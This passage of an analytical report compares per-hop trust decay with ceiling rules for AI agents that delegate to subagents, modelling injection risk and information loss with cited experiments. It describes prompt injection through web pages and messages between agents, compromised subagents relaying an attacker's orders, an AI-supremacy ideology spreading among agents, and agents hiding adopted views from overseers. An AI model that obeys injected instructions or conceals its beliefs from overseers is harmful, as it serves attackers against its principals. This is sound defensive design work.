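Systems that report the hop count honestly can still disagree about it, because an agent might start a new agent, send work to one that is already running, or leave a file for another to read. Sato puts the depth counter in a record that exists only for newly created agents, so handing work to an existing agent doesn't lower it. OAuth, the standard that lets one application use another on a person's behalf, has an extension that can list the earlier parties in a chain. Asor points out that this list is only informational and can't enforce limits across two or more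 hops.

The best reply is to take the counting away from the agents. In *Bounded Agents*, the surrounding infrastructure keeps the record, signs it when the session starts and checks it before every action. Microsoft requires each subagent's depth to be one more than its caller's and links the entries with hashes so that later changes can be detected. But its chain check doesn't verify the signature when it doesn't recognise the caller, so an unknown caller's link can pass without proof that the caller made it, though a separate registry check requires the caller to exist and be active. An organisation that runs every agent in the chain can close such gaps more easily than several organisations that each see part of it.

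The ceiling also needs an honest record of what the caller held, but it is less sensitive to omissions than decay is. Every omission raises latitude under decay, while leaving out an agent that narrowed nothing doesn't change the result under the ceiling.

### The same work, split differently

Sato describes a travel itinerary with eight suppliers, each with its own specialist agent. Suppose d is 0.9. If one orchestrator calls all eight specialists, each is at hop 1 and has a latitude of 0.9. If the specialists call one another in a line, the eighth has a latitude of only 0.43. The agents and bookings are the same, but the eighth agent in the line can't do anything that requires a latitude of 0.6.

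Decay adds no penalty for splitting work among several subagents, even where it should. Like the ceiling, it doesn't limit the number of subagents, so two that each get 90 per cent of a £1,000 spending limit can spend £1,800 between them. *Trust Computation for the TrustChain Bilateral Ledger Protocol* (Iftode, 2026) proposes budget splitting, which would address this because the subagents would share one sum.

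Defenders of decay can fairly argue that splitting a task among more agents changes the risk, because each extra agent could make a mistake or be taken over. If an added agent rewrites the request or reads outside material, there is some reason to give the next agent a lower trust score.

The hop count is a poor record of that exposure. Sato forbids the specialists to message each other, so everything goes through the orchestrator. Suppose the hotel agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and includes them in its report, which the orchestrator then uses to write the transfer agent's task. The hidden text has passed through two agents, yet the transfer agent is still at hop 1 with a latitude of 0.9. An agent also loses a tenth of its latitude when the agent before it only forwards a signed copy of the request and reads nothing else. A designer could correct this by reducing latitude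 only at hops where an agent reads outside material or rewrites the instruction. Latitude would then stay level at the other hops, which the ceiling allows but per-hop decay does not.

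## Does the risk of a compromised agent justify decay?

Every agent added to a chain is one more that an attacker could take over. Suppose the module lead in the bug-fix example, at hop 2, reads a web page with hidden instructions and starts following them. The coder, tester and release agent below it then receive the attacker's orders from a caller they have no reason to doubt. The further down the chain an agent is, the more chances there were for this to happen, and the less sure it can be that its instructions came from the principal. Per-hop decay accounts for this by lowering the limit on what agents may do at each hop.

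*Bounded Agents* also assumes that an attacker will get into some part of the system, and observes that every handoff adds a place where that can happen. It then proves that an attacker who takes over a subagent can do no more damage than the subagent's scope and remaining budget allow. These can equal its caller's but never exceed them. Justifying decay would also require showing that the risk grows quickly enough with the length of the chain to warrant cutting trust at every hop.

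### How fast the risk grows

Let p be the probability that a handoff corrupts an instruction, so that what the subagent receives no longer comes from the principal. Assume for now that p is the same at every hop, that handoffs fail independently, and that no later agent repairs the damage. An instruction then arrives genuine after n hops with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of corruption is:

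C(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each hop has a 1 per cent chance of corruption, the chance rises to 4.9 per cent after five hops and 9.6 per cent after ten.

On this argument d should equal 1 − p, which makes 0.9 a strange choice. It would mean that attackers corrupt one handoff in ten and that a five-hop chain delivers a false instruction 41 per cent of the time. A company that believed this should stop using the chain, because decay would still let the first subagent act with 90 per cent of full latitude on orders that were false one time in ten.

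A realistic p depends on how often attackers target a handoff and how often they succeed. Experiments can measure the success rate. In a six-agent system described in *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), instructions planted in messages between agents succeeded 31 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent for attacks on the orchestrator through the user's interface. At 31 per cent, p reaches 0.01 only if attackers target about one handoff in 31. If they target one in a thousand, p is about 0.0003 and the chance of corruption after ten hops is 0.3 per cent. A d of 0.9 would be justified only if attackers targeted nearly a third of all handoffs.

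Experiments can't supply the first number, because the researchers launch every attack themselves. It must also vary a great deal, since an agent that summarises email from strangers encounters more hidden instructions than one that reads only its company's own code. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that when a chain crosses into another organisation, a company can neither see nor control how a compromise there reaches its own agents. Any single value of p for a whole chain is therefore a guess.

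### Why the stakes matter more than the length

An agent that doubts its instruction still has to decide whether to follow it. The threshold H / (B + H) applies again, where B is the benefit of acting on a genuine instruction and H the harm of acting on a false one. Since the instruction is genuine with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, the agent should obey as long as:

n ≤ ln(H / (B + H)) / ln(1 − p)

The table gives the largest number of hops that passes this test, for three levels of harm and three values of p.

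| Harm from a false instruction | Probability of being genuine needed | p = 0.001 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H = 2B | 0.667 | 405 | 40 | 7 |
| H = 20B | 0.952 | 48 | 4 | 0 |
| H = 200B | 0.995 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

When H is much larger than B, the limit is roughly B / (p × H) hops, so ten times the harm cuts the limit to about a tenth. With p at 0.01, an agent can tidy up a shared document at the end of almost any chain anyone would build, but it shouldn't delete the only copy of a customer database on an instruction relayed even once.

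A defender of decay can reply that this is decay, with d set to 0.99 and each action's threshold set by its stakes. That's algebraically correct, and such a system would be sensible, but it would behave very differently from one with a d of 0.9 and thresholds chosen by feel. An action that needs 0.6 would be available up to 50 hops down the chain instead of four. The most dangerous actions would need 0.995 instead of, say, 0.9, so even the first subagent couldn't take them. A steep general discount is too strict with ordinary actions and can be too lenient with the most dangerous ones.

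The release agent in the bug-fix example is a borderline case. At hop 5, with p at 0.01, it should publish based on the message alone if a malicious patch would do up to 19 times as much harm as a genuine one does good. For widely used software the harm could easily be greater, and then, by this argument, the agent should not publish. That is because of the damage a bad patch could do, and the same concern would apply at hop 2 if a patch could do 50 times as much harm as good.

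The compounding formula can be applied to the earlier example of an order to email the customer database to a stranger. Suppose p is 0.01 and such orders are 50 times as common among corrupted instructions as among genuine ones. Before reading the order, an agent at hop 5 should put the chance that it is corrupted at 4.9 per cent, and an agent at hop 1 should put it at 1 per cent. After reading it, they should raise those estimates to 72 per cent and 34 per cent. Both should refuse if the harm from obeying a corrupted order is at least twice the benefit of obeying a genuine one. For a routine order, equally common in both groups, the estimates stay at 4.9 per cent and 1 per cent.

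### Agents that fail together

The compounding formula treats the risk at each handoff as independent. In practice, the agents in a chain often run the same model with similar system prompts and read the same documents, so a trick that fools one will probably fool the next.

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead the agents adopting them to pass them on. The researchers put one agent carrying such an idea into a team of six coding agents and checked the others' memory files at the end. An ideology of AI supremacy over people spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B or Gemini 3 Flash, but didn't take hold among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Harmless ideas, such as a devotion to whales, spread more widely. A short warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic,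 which makes the Claude models, but the warning's effect doesn't depend on the comparison between models. If the choice of model and a line in the prompt largely determine whether an agent succumbs, agents that share both will tend to resist or succumb together.

Let q be the probability that a shared cause of this kind corrupts the whole chain. The chance of corruption becomes:

C(n) = 1 − (1 − q) × (1 − p)ⁿ

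Two chains with the same 1 per cent risk at one hop illustrate the effect. In the first, the risk at each handoff is independent. In the second, most of the risk comes from a shared cause, with q at 0.009 and p at 0.001.

| Hops | Independent risk | Mostly shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.9% |

In the second chain, length hardly matters. An action with H = 20B is worth taking up to 39 hops from the principal instead of four. An action with H = 200B isn't worth taking even at hop 0, because the orchestrator's instruction is genuine with probability 0.991 and the action needs 0.995.

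A chain can still be dangerous when its agents' risks have a shared cause. If a designer keeps p at 0.01 and discovers an additional shared risk, q, of 5 per cent, the chance of corruption rises to 9.7 per cent after five hops and 14.1 per cent after ten. Every action with H = 20B then fails the test, even at hop 0. But the shared risk calls for equal caution at every position, whereas decay restricts the last agent most and the orchestrator not at all. Running different models in the same chain, or adding a warning to the shared prompt, would reduce q directly. Nobody has measured p and q separately in working systems, so how much each contributes to the risk is unknown.

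### Whether a compromise survives the journey

The formula also assumes that a corrupted instruction stays corrupted. That is plausible where agents do as they are told. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes subagents that carry out an orchestrator's instructions without checking them independently, so that one compromised agent becomes a relay for the attack. But suppose each later agent has a probability r of ignoring or correcting the corrupted part. Then:

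C(n+1) = (1 − r) × C(n) + p × (1 − C(n))

Over a long chain, the chance of corruption levels off at p / (p + r). With p at 0.01 and r at 0.3, it is 2.7 per cent after five hops, 3.1 per cent after ten, and never more than 3.3 per cent. Even a moderate rate of recovery therefore removes most of the reason to trust the tenth agent less than the fifth.

Some experiments found that agents can recover from corruption. In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) gave five agents running the same model a yes-or-no question about a person, such as whether they earn more than $50,000 a year. The researchers replaced one agent's answer with one based on the person's gender and counted how many later decisions changed. In a chain, the effect mostly faded from one agent to the next, and it was larger when the planted answer came later. With the model Gemma-4-26B-A4B, the average share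 of later decisions that changed rose from 17 per cent when the planted answer was the first agent's to 30 per cent when it was the fourth's. So how recently the corruption had entered mattered more than how far the chain had run, and an agent's hop count doesn't show how recently corruption entered.

The recovery may be largely due to the set-up, in which every agent could see the person's details. A release agent that sees only its caller's message has less information to recover with. Passing through another agent could also make a corrupted message more persuasive. In a version where the last agent reported back to the first, a biased answer from the last agent changed the first agent's final decision about 14 per cent of the time. When the biased answer came from the second-to-last agent and the last agent paraphrased it, the decision changed 28 per cent of the time. Chataigner and colleagues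 suggest that blunt bias is easier to spot than paraphrased bias.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also ran chains of up to ten hops in which each agent met the next briefly and then lost its conversation history, keeping only its files. Some ideas infected new agents as readily at late hops as at early ones, but their content faded. A message about American dominance, for instance, turned into a remark about the servers that the agents ran on. Such an idea would be of little use to an attacker who wants one particular file deleted. However, the researchers had selected these ideas for their ability to survive two hops. Ideas selected for spreading through direct contact mostly failed when they had to pass through an intermediary in the coding team. Depth therefore seems to offer some protection, but less against attacks designed to survive multiple hops.

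In *Believed but Not Said* (2026), the attackers' view spread through group discussions and then levelled off. Of the agents that eventually adopted it privately, about 80 per cent had done so by the fourth round. The final share ranged from 31 to 76 per cent depending on the model. Rounds of discussion aren't hops, but a plateau whose height depends on the model fits a shared weakness better than a risk that keeps compounding. The agents' public messages revealed only about a third of the cases, so a caller or overseer relying on them would miss most of them.

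### Does depth or layout predict the damage?

A chain is only sometimes the most dangerous way to connect a given number of agents, though it should always be if length drove the risk. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to a single agent and to teams of four specialists running GPT-4o. Specialists in a star communicated only with an orchestrator, those in a chain each received the previous agent's output, and those in a mesh all communicated with one another. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks that each arrangement completed.

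| Type of task | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser | 10.0 | 31.0 | 16.0 | 7.0 |
| Writing code | 9.4 | 17.5 | 42.5 | 20.6 |
| Using a desktop computer | 4.5 | 9.1 | 15.9 | 13.6 |

The chain was the worst layout for code, and the star was the worst for browsing. The chain was also the worst for desktop tasks, but the gap between it and the mesh was only one task out of 44 harmful requests. The underlying model made a bigger difference than the layout. GPT-5.4 completed no harmful coding tasks and at most 3 per cent of the browser tasks, however the researchers divided the roles.

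Here the user was the attacker and no agent was compromised, so every instruction was genuine in the sense the compounding formula uses. The teams failed because each specialist saw a harmless-looking fragment of a harmful job. Giving later agents less latitude might have stopped some of these tasks, but it would not have made any agent better at recognising them as harmful.

*ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the case that matters more for decay, in which one agent inside the system is malicious. It ran 1,356 test cases on six widely used multi-agent systems. CAMEL and AgentVerse have the same number of agents, yet on coding tasks with GPT-4o-mini, attempts to divert the system from its user's instructions succeeded 20 per cent of the time against CAMEL and 48 per cent against AgentVerse. CAMEL did better partly because it is less capable, and an agent that can't do its own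 task often can't carry out an attacker's instructions. When nobody attacked it, CAMEL solved only 14 per cent of the coding tasks, compared with AgentVerse's 58 per cent.

The most dangerous agent to have compromised also changed with the attacker's aim. In CAMEL running GPT-4o, it was the critic when the attacker wanted to redirect the system, the agent that specifies the task when the attacker wanted to disrupt it, and the assistant when the attacker wanted to steal data. A rule that assigns latitude by position can't fit all three cases. An and colleagues used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, which are old models, so their success rates are weak evidence about current systems. The differences between systems running the same model are more informative.

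The number of connections each agent has may predict spread better than depth does. In the experiment in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026), a third of the agents exposed to a piece of content adopted it, whether each agent had two, four or five neighbours. The content eventually reached 20 per cent of the other agents when each agent had two neighbours and 33 per cent with four, and the share did not rise further with five. The model followed a rule about source reliability in all 420 decisions, so the constant adoption rate may reflect the rule more than the model's own judgement. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the same architecture can raise or lower risk depending on the model, the roles and what the designer wants to protect.

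### What decay protects in the patch example

The bug-fix chain has six agents. If every caller passes on all the latitude it can, each agent has 1.0 under the ceiling, for a total of 6.0. Under decay with d at 0.9 the total is:

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656 + 0.590 = 4.69

If an attacker is equally likely to take over any of the six agents, decay therefore reduces the latitude exposed to attack by about 22 per cent on average. The reduction varies widely by position. It is zero for the orchestrator, 10 per cent for the planner and 41 per cent for the release agent. The tester and the release agent account for more than half of the total reduction.

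This count slightly understates the benefit of decay, because an attacker who controls one agent can also give orders to those below it. The latitude of the compromised agent and every agent below it, added up over the six possible cases, is 21 under the ceiling and 15.0 under decay, a reduction of 29 per cent. But if a shared cause compromises all six agents at once, the attacker controls an orchestrator with a latitude of 1.0 under either rule.

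Adding up latitude also assumes that the scale measures possible harm, which may not be true. A simpler test is to count the agents that could publish a malicious patch, which requires 0.6 on that scale. All six could under the ceiling, and all but the release agent could under decay.

A designer can do better under the ceiling by deliberately passing on less trust. Suppose the orchestrator keeps 1.0 but passes on 0.6, the minimum needed to publish, and every later caller also passes on 0.6.

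| | Ceiling, nothing narrowed | Decay, d = 0.9 | Ceiling, 0.6 after the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total latitude | 6.0 | 4.69 | 4.0 |
| Agents able to publish | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Release agent can do its job | Yes | No | Yes |

The third arrangement exposes less latitude than decay and still allows the patch to be published. The designer could reduce the exposure further by having the orchestrator call the release agent directly with 0.6 and keeping the other four agents at 0.5. The total would then be 3.6, and only two agents could publish.

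Neither rule does much about attacks that travel up the chain. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* describes attackers taking over a subagent with few privileges and using its reports to plant instructions in the agents above it. Reducing the subagent's latitude doesn't prevent this, because the agents above it have at least as much. Either rule holds only if callers treat results as information, not as instructions, as Anthropic asks Claude to do.

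Limits on what an agent may do, and in which combinations, have better evidence behind them than limits based on its depth in the chain. *Bounded Agents* simulates a model that an attacker fully controls by inserting the attacker's action straight after the first legitimate one. On AgentDojo, a standard set of tests for attacks on agents, its design cut the success rate of data theft from between 75 and 100 per cent, depending on the type of task, to zero. It did so mainly by refusing to let one session both read confidential data and send it outside. None of this protection required latitude to shrink at every hop. The share of legitimate tasks completed fell by 8.6 or 13.9 percentage points, depending on the setting.

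*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) also supports aiming caution at particular agents. In its model of group discussion, each agent's opinion is a weighted mixture of its starting belief, its current view and its neighbours' views. One stubborn and persuasive agent could pull a whole group towards its position. Making every agent more resistant to influence reduced the danger but also made it harder for the group to agree. Lowering the weight on agents that looked hostile protected the group and kept it working. These agents were peers in a discussion, not callers and subagents, but decay resembles making every agent more resistant, since it discounts every agent's instructions by the same factor whether or not the agent looks suspicious.

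The security case for decay is strongest when no one narrows the authority passed down the chain. Developers leave defaults in place, callers that are themselves language models may hand over everything they hold, and a compromised caller has no reason to limit what it passes on. A mandatory cut at each hop then removes some authority that an attacker could have used, and a compromised agent can't waive the cut. But a developer can get the same guarantee by setting each subagent's maximum authority in software outside the model, at a level chosen for its job.

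## How much of an instruction is lost in restatement at each hop?

An instruction can change even in a chain that no attacker has touched. For example, the principal might limit a release to beta testers, and that limit might drop out before the instruction reaches the release agent. Because each restatement can drop or alter something, those who think trust should shrink at every hop argue that agents further down the chain should have less freedom to act on their instructions.

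### The constant-loss model

Relay fidelity is the share of a message's content that survives when one agent restates it for the next. If every hop has the same fidelity f, the share left after n hops is:

F(n) = fⁿ

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* assumes a 3 per cent loss at each hop, so f is 0.97. After five hops, about 14 per cent of the principal's intent would be lost. The formula has the same form as per-hop decay, which may tempt readers to set d equal to f.

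In the model, every hop loses the same share and no later agent recovers what an earlier one dropped. Experiments can test both assumptions.

The effect of a 3 per cent loss also depends on what it is a share of. Suppose a request contains twelve details, and each has a 97 per cent chance of surviving each hop, independently of the others. After five hops, any one detail has an 86 per cent chance of being intact, but all twelve have only a 16 per cent chance. An agent that needs one detail should therefore be much more confident in the message than an agent that needs all twelve. Some losses are also worse than others. An agent will probably ask for a missing version number, but it has no reason to ask about a "beta testers only" restriction it never received.

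### Agents that only pass the message on

In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had language models translate short English documents into another language and back, up to 100 times. They scored the results from 0 to 1 by the share of statements that the original supported. When Llama 3.1 8B translated news articles, the score fell by an average of 0.004 per round through French and 0.018 through Thai. With Mistral 7B, it fell by 0.007 and 0.038.

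Over the same number of rounds, the fastest loss was more than nine times the slowest. In one Thai chain, a story about a lorry driver fined for dropping a load of slabs became a story about a bus being fined, and by the fiftieth round the bus was receiving compensation. The models were small and are now old, and each round contained two translations, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a current agent loses when it delegates in plain English.

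*Faithful, Not Corrective* (Zeng, 2026) comes closer to real delegation. A program wrote work briefs, each with twelve made-up facts such as who owned a ticket, when it was due and what was forbidden. An agent rewrote the full brief for the next agent, which saw only that message and rewrote it in turn, and so on for six hops. Zeng ran the chains in five formats, from free prose to a structured form with fixed headings. After each hop, a strong model answered twelve questions from the message alone, and a program compared its answers with the original facts.

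When the agents ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the messages kept at least 97.3 per cent of the facts after six hops in every format. A loss of 3 per cent at each hop would have left 83.3 per cent. Most of the small loss occurred at the first hop, when an agent put the brief into the required format. When the agents wrote in ordinary prose and were also told to convey every fact and keep names, numbers and codes word for word, the messages lost nothing.

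Zeng then ran the chains with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model small enough to run on a home computer. After six hops, 61 to 82 per cent of the facts survived. The table shows four of the formats. Its last column, calculated from Zeng's figures, gives the average share of the remaining facts lost at each hop after the first.

| Format, small model | Correct after hop 1 | Correct after hop 6 | Loss per later hop |
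|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, told to keep every fact | 96.2% | 81.7% | 3.2% |
| JSON with fixed headings | 80.0% | 75.3% | 1.2% |
| Lines of subject, relation, object | 81.9% | 61.2% | 5.7% |
| List of labels and values | 76.5% | 62.3% | 4.0% |

The first row fits the 3 per cent assumption almost exactly and supports it better than any other measurement here, but it comes from a tiny model using the format in which it did best. In JSON, the same model lost a fifth of the facts at the first hop and very little afterwards. A constant loss rate per hop, chosen to match the JSON chain at hop 6, would greatly underestimate the loss at hop 1.

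Real agents do other work while they pass messages on, so Zeng had each DeepSeek agent first analyse which item in the brief was most urgent. Messages grew by 24 to 53 per cent, but the share of facts that survived changed by less than two percentage points. Zeng didn't repeat this test with the small model, where extra work might do more harm. The briefs were also short, neat and in English, and every agent was told to preserve everything, which a caller splitting up a job usually doesn't want.

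### Agents that change the message

Zeng cites a much more alarming result from *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in which accuracy fell from 90.7 to 22.5 per cent over five stages. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of general knowledge, and compared one agent with chains of agents that received no additional information.

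| Agents | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90.7% |
| 2 | 41.2% |
| 3 | 43.5% |
| 5 | 22.5% |

Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25 per cent, and the five-agent chain did no better than that. The model scores 90.7 per cent by itself, so the last agent presumably had no usable version of the question.

The loss also varies from hop to hop. After a standard correction for lucky guesses, one agent could answer 88 per cent of the questions, two agents 22 per cent, three agents 25 per cent and five agents none. If each handoff had kept the same share as the first, the three-agent chain would have answered 5 per cent. The form of the message also mattered a great deal. A three-agent chain scored 75.2 per cent in a variant labelled "posterior", the paper's term for the probabilities of the possible answers.

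Ao and colleagues also prove a result that helps to explain the difference between these chains and Zeng's. Let Y be the right answer and M(i) the message after i hops. If no agent brings in new information, and if the score is logarithmic loss, a common measure of how good a set of probabilities is, then the total lost over n hops is:

I(Y; M(0) | M(1)) + I(Y; M(1) | M(2)) + … + I(Y; M(n−1) | M(n))

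Each term measures how much more someone who has read the later message could learn about the right answer from the earlier one. No term can be negative, so a restatement by itself never adds information. But a term can be zero, and the terms need not be equal. Ao and colleagues conclude that a longer chain need not be worse if the extra stage preserves what the decision needs, and that a short chain can be very destructive.

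When a chain of models solves maths problems, a lot can depend on one badly worded handoff. In *The Decomposition Tax* (2026), Bu, Peng and colleagues split the solving of a problem into three or four stages and ran 21 models on sets of 200 problems. Each stage after the first received either the previous stage's output alone or that output and the original problem. The largest difference was for Gemma 3 12B, which solved 15.0 per cent of one set without the original and 55.5 per cent with it. The same model solved 79.5 per cent in a single call, so the chain solved fewer problems even when every stage had the original.

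Bu and colleagues then changed the instruction for a single stage. When they told Gemma 3 12B to list "the numerical quantities given and exactly what is asked", hiding the problem from later stages lowered accuracy by 36.5 percentage points. When they also asked for "every relationship stated between them", accuracy fell by only 7.0 points. The number of hops, the model and the problems stayed the same. Under the first instruction, the model could write down 40 and 15 but leave out that one was a price and the other a discount on it. An orchestrator makes the same sort of mistake when it passes on a file name and a deadline but leaves out the restrictions.

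Across the 118 main tests, scores fell by an average of 15.2 points when handoffs condensed the problem and 3.9 when they restated it. Scores also fell for newer models. Gemma 4 12B lost 37.0 points on one set, although it could solve 86.5 per cent of those problems in a single call.

Bu and colleagues tested only small models, with at most 24 billion parameters, but Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, tested much stronger ones, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one arrangement, a single agent played eight lives and remembered everything. In the other, eight agents played one life each, and each left the next a note of at most 300 characters. That was enough space for the rules, since each game's designer had stated them all within the limit, and agents that received the designer's note nearly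 always won.

All six models did worse in a chain than as a single agent. The chain's gain from experience was 19 to 48 per cent smaller, depending on the model, and its eighth agent played about as well as the single agent had in its third or fourth life. When a note by one of the two strongest models stated a fact correctly, the next note also did so 87 to 89 per cent of the time. That loss of 11 to 13 per cent per hop is far steeper than 3 per cent, even though these are some of the best models available. At 89 per cent, a fact would have a 56 per cent chance of surviving five more notes if the losses were independent.

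Yet performance improved along the chain, because each agent also learned from its own experience. The agents were passing on their own discoveries, not an order that was complete at the start. In delegation, the result applies best to what agents find out along the way, such as the tester's discovery that the patch breaks an old version of the program.

### What later agents can see

Liu ran two further chains to find out where the loss came from. When each new agent received the full record of earlier lives, it did about as well as the agent that had lived them, so changing agents caused almost no loss. When the agents still received 300-character notes, but the writer of each note could read the full record, the chain recovered 70 per cent of the loss for GPT-6.1 Sol and 82 per cent for GPT-6 Astra in the ten games where each model had lost most. Most of the loss for these two models,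 the strongest, therefore came from writing summaries of summaries. For the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra, the chain recovered 40 per cent. Asking for more careful notes, or for a ledger of what the agents had confirmed and ruled out, made little difference.

Re-anchoring means giving an agent the source again so that it can check an action against the principal's original request. Bu and colleagues found that it works best right after the handoff that loses information. When the second handoff was the lossy one, showing Gemma 3 12B the problem again right after it recovered 23.5 of the 25.0 points gained by showing it to every later stage. Showing it to the stage before the lossy handoff made the results 2.5 points worse than doing nothing. Showing only half the problem barely helped, so a few quoted phrases from the principal may not adequately replace the full request.

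Re-anchoring can also limit the effect of a mistake already in the chain. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, put a wrong intermediate step and a wrong answer into the first stage of a four-stage chain. With Qwen3-14B, the chain kept 37 per cent of its normal accuracy when later stages saw only the previous message, and 69 per cent when all three later stages also saw the problem. Showing them the problem improved accuracy after the fault for all four models, by 23 to 39 percentage points. Nearly all the benefit for Qwen3-14B came from showing the problem to the first stage after the error, which added about 60 tokens (pieces of text) per problem. Replacing the problem's words with blanks removed most of the benefit, so longer prompts can't explain most of it.

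Passing along the whole conversation sends the error as well as the request, so the source has to be something the mistaken agent didn't write.

In a test by Ao and colleagues, a planner that assigned resources to tasks from short reports got five of eight cases right. A second agent that reviewed the plan using the same reports also got five right, while a reviewer that could ask for the complete records got all eight. Eight cases are very few, but Ao and colleagues also calculated that the planner and the first reviewer had done as well as the reports allowed, so rereading them more carefully wouldn't have helped.

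In some chains, every agent sees the original question and all earlier answers. Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Cascade*, ran 500 such chains on questions from ten fields, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. Each agent wrote an improved answer. To measure hallucination, the researchers split each answer into separate claims and scored how poorly reference facts and a judging model supported them. In chains of three agents, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last, while factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

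The last agent made fewer unsupported claims than the first but was slightly less accurate, with accuracy falling by only about one percentage point per handoff. Trusting later agents less would fit the fall in accuracy but would be the wrong response to the fall in unsupported claims. Chains of three are too short to show whether accuracy would keep falling.

The table compares the main results. In Liu's rows, the score is out of five and comes from the ten games where GPT-6.1 Sol lost most.

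| Experiment | What agents did with the message | Access to the original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Restated all of it | None | At least 97.3% kept after six hops |
| Zeng, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Restated all of it | None | 61–82% kept after six hops |
| Bu and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B | Condensed and solved in stages | None | 15.0% solved |
| Bu and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B | Condensed and solved in stages | Every stage | 55.5% solved |
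| Liu, GPT-6.1 Sol | Summarised the last note and one life | None | Score of 1.65 |
| Liu, GPT-6.1 Sol | Summarised the full record | Writer of each note | Score of 3.47 |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Improved the previous answers | Every agent | Accuracy 0.789 to 0.769 |

A strong model is enough to keep losses small when it only has to repeat the message, but not when it has to condense it. A chain that must condense does much better if the agent after the summary, or the one writing the next summary, can go back to the source. A designer who knew how strong the models were, whether they had to condense, and whether they could return to the source could make a fair guess at how much the chain would lose. Knowing the number of hops would improve that guess little, except where weak models restate the message repeatedly.

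### Errors that become harder to notice

Even if the amount lost doesn't grow steadily, the remaining errors may become harder to see, and then an agent late in the chain can't rely on its own suspicion to catch them. This is a good argument for shrinking trust at every hop.

Singh and Pawar, in *The Hallucination Snowball*, give this some support. They planted 346 false statements in the first stage of a four-agent system for financial analysis. A false figure would enter a calculation, then a written explanation, then an approved conclusion. GPT-4o spotted 72.0 per cent of the errors at the first stage and 50.9 per cent at the last. They estimate the chance that an error escapes detection at each of the three handoffs as 24.6, 48.3 and 89.3 per cent. A constant rate would fit these estimates badly, because the last is more than three times the first.

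Zeng's experiment shows that an error can pass through several hops unchanged. After the third hop, Zeng replaced the name of a task's owner with another plausible name and let the small model continue. Three hops later, the wrong name was still there in 83 to 100 per cent of chains, depending on the format. In matching chains without the change, the right name remained in 86 to 100 per cent. No agent could have corrected the name, since nothing else in the brief showed it was wrong. The change had no detectable effect on the other eleven facts.

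Agents can accurately relay a message that is already wrong. Even if every agent since hop 3 has relayed an instruction accurately, the agent at hop 6 can't infer from this what happened before hop 3. Its confidence should depend on the worst handoff above it, which can't be identified from the hop count.

Singh and Pawar reduced the share of errors that survived from 58.4 to 16.2 per cent by checking at each handoff with tools that look things up in the source documents. A single check at the end with the same tools was only 2.3 percentage points better than no check. They recommend putting most effort into the first handoff because errors were easiest to catch early. Shrinking trust at every hop instead limits the last agent most, after the error has already become part of the conclusion.

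### Doubting a message and restricting an agent

An agent that doubts its instruction can act on it, refuse, or check it against the source. Decay takes no account of checking. Let q be the chance that the message no longer matches what the principal wanted and k the cost of checking, with B and H still the benefit and harm of acting. If a check always reveals a mismatch, the average results are:

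- acting at once: (1 − q) × B − q × H
- refusing: 0
- checking, then acting if the message is right: (1 − q) × B − k

Suppose the chance q that a request has lost its meaning is 14 per cent, the loss after five hops, the benefit B of acting on an intact request is 1, and the loss k from checking is 0.05. If the harm H from acting on a corrupted request is 2, acting at once is worth 0.58 and checking is worth 0.81. If H is 20, acting at once is worth −1.94 and checking is still worth 0.81. Refusing is worth 0 in either case. The possibility of lost meaning is therefore a reason to check the request, and a reason to refuse only if the agent can't check.

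Checks are rarely perfect. If a check catches only 80 per cent of mismatches, its value falls to 0.25 at H = 20 and to just below zero at H = 30, where refusing is better. The most harmful actions may therefore need more than a reread of the request, such as a direct question to the principal. For ordinary actions, even a fairly poor check is better than a ban.

If a restriction is lost in restatement, a release agent told to "publish the patch" sees nothing suspicious in its orders, so the decision to check shouldn't depend on the agent's own doubt. The system can require a check before any action that is hard to undo, whatever the message looks like, and can supply the request from its own records so that the agent doesn't depend on its caller's version.

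The original request also can't settle everything, so re-anchoring works best for the limits the principal stated. If the principal wrote only "fix the bug and release the patch", the release agent can't tell from the request whether to run a trial on a small group first. The request also doesn't include what the chain has learned since, and Liu's results suggest keeping the full record of the work and letting agents consult that too.

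Sometimes an agent can't reach the source. The caller may belong to another company that won't share its customer's request, the request may contain medical details that a subagent shouldn't read, or the principal may be asleep and the instruction ambiguous. The agent must then either act or refuse, and a less reliable message justifies less latitude. With q at 0.14, the agent should refuse if the harm would be more than about six times the benefit.

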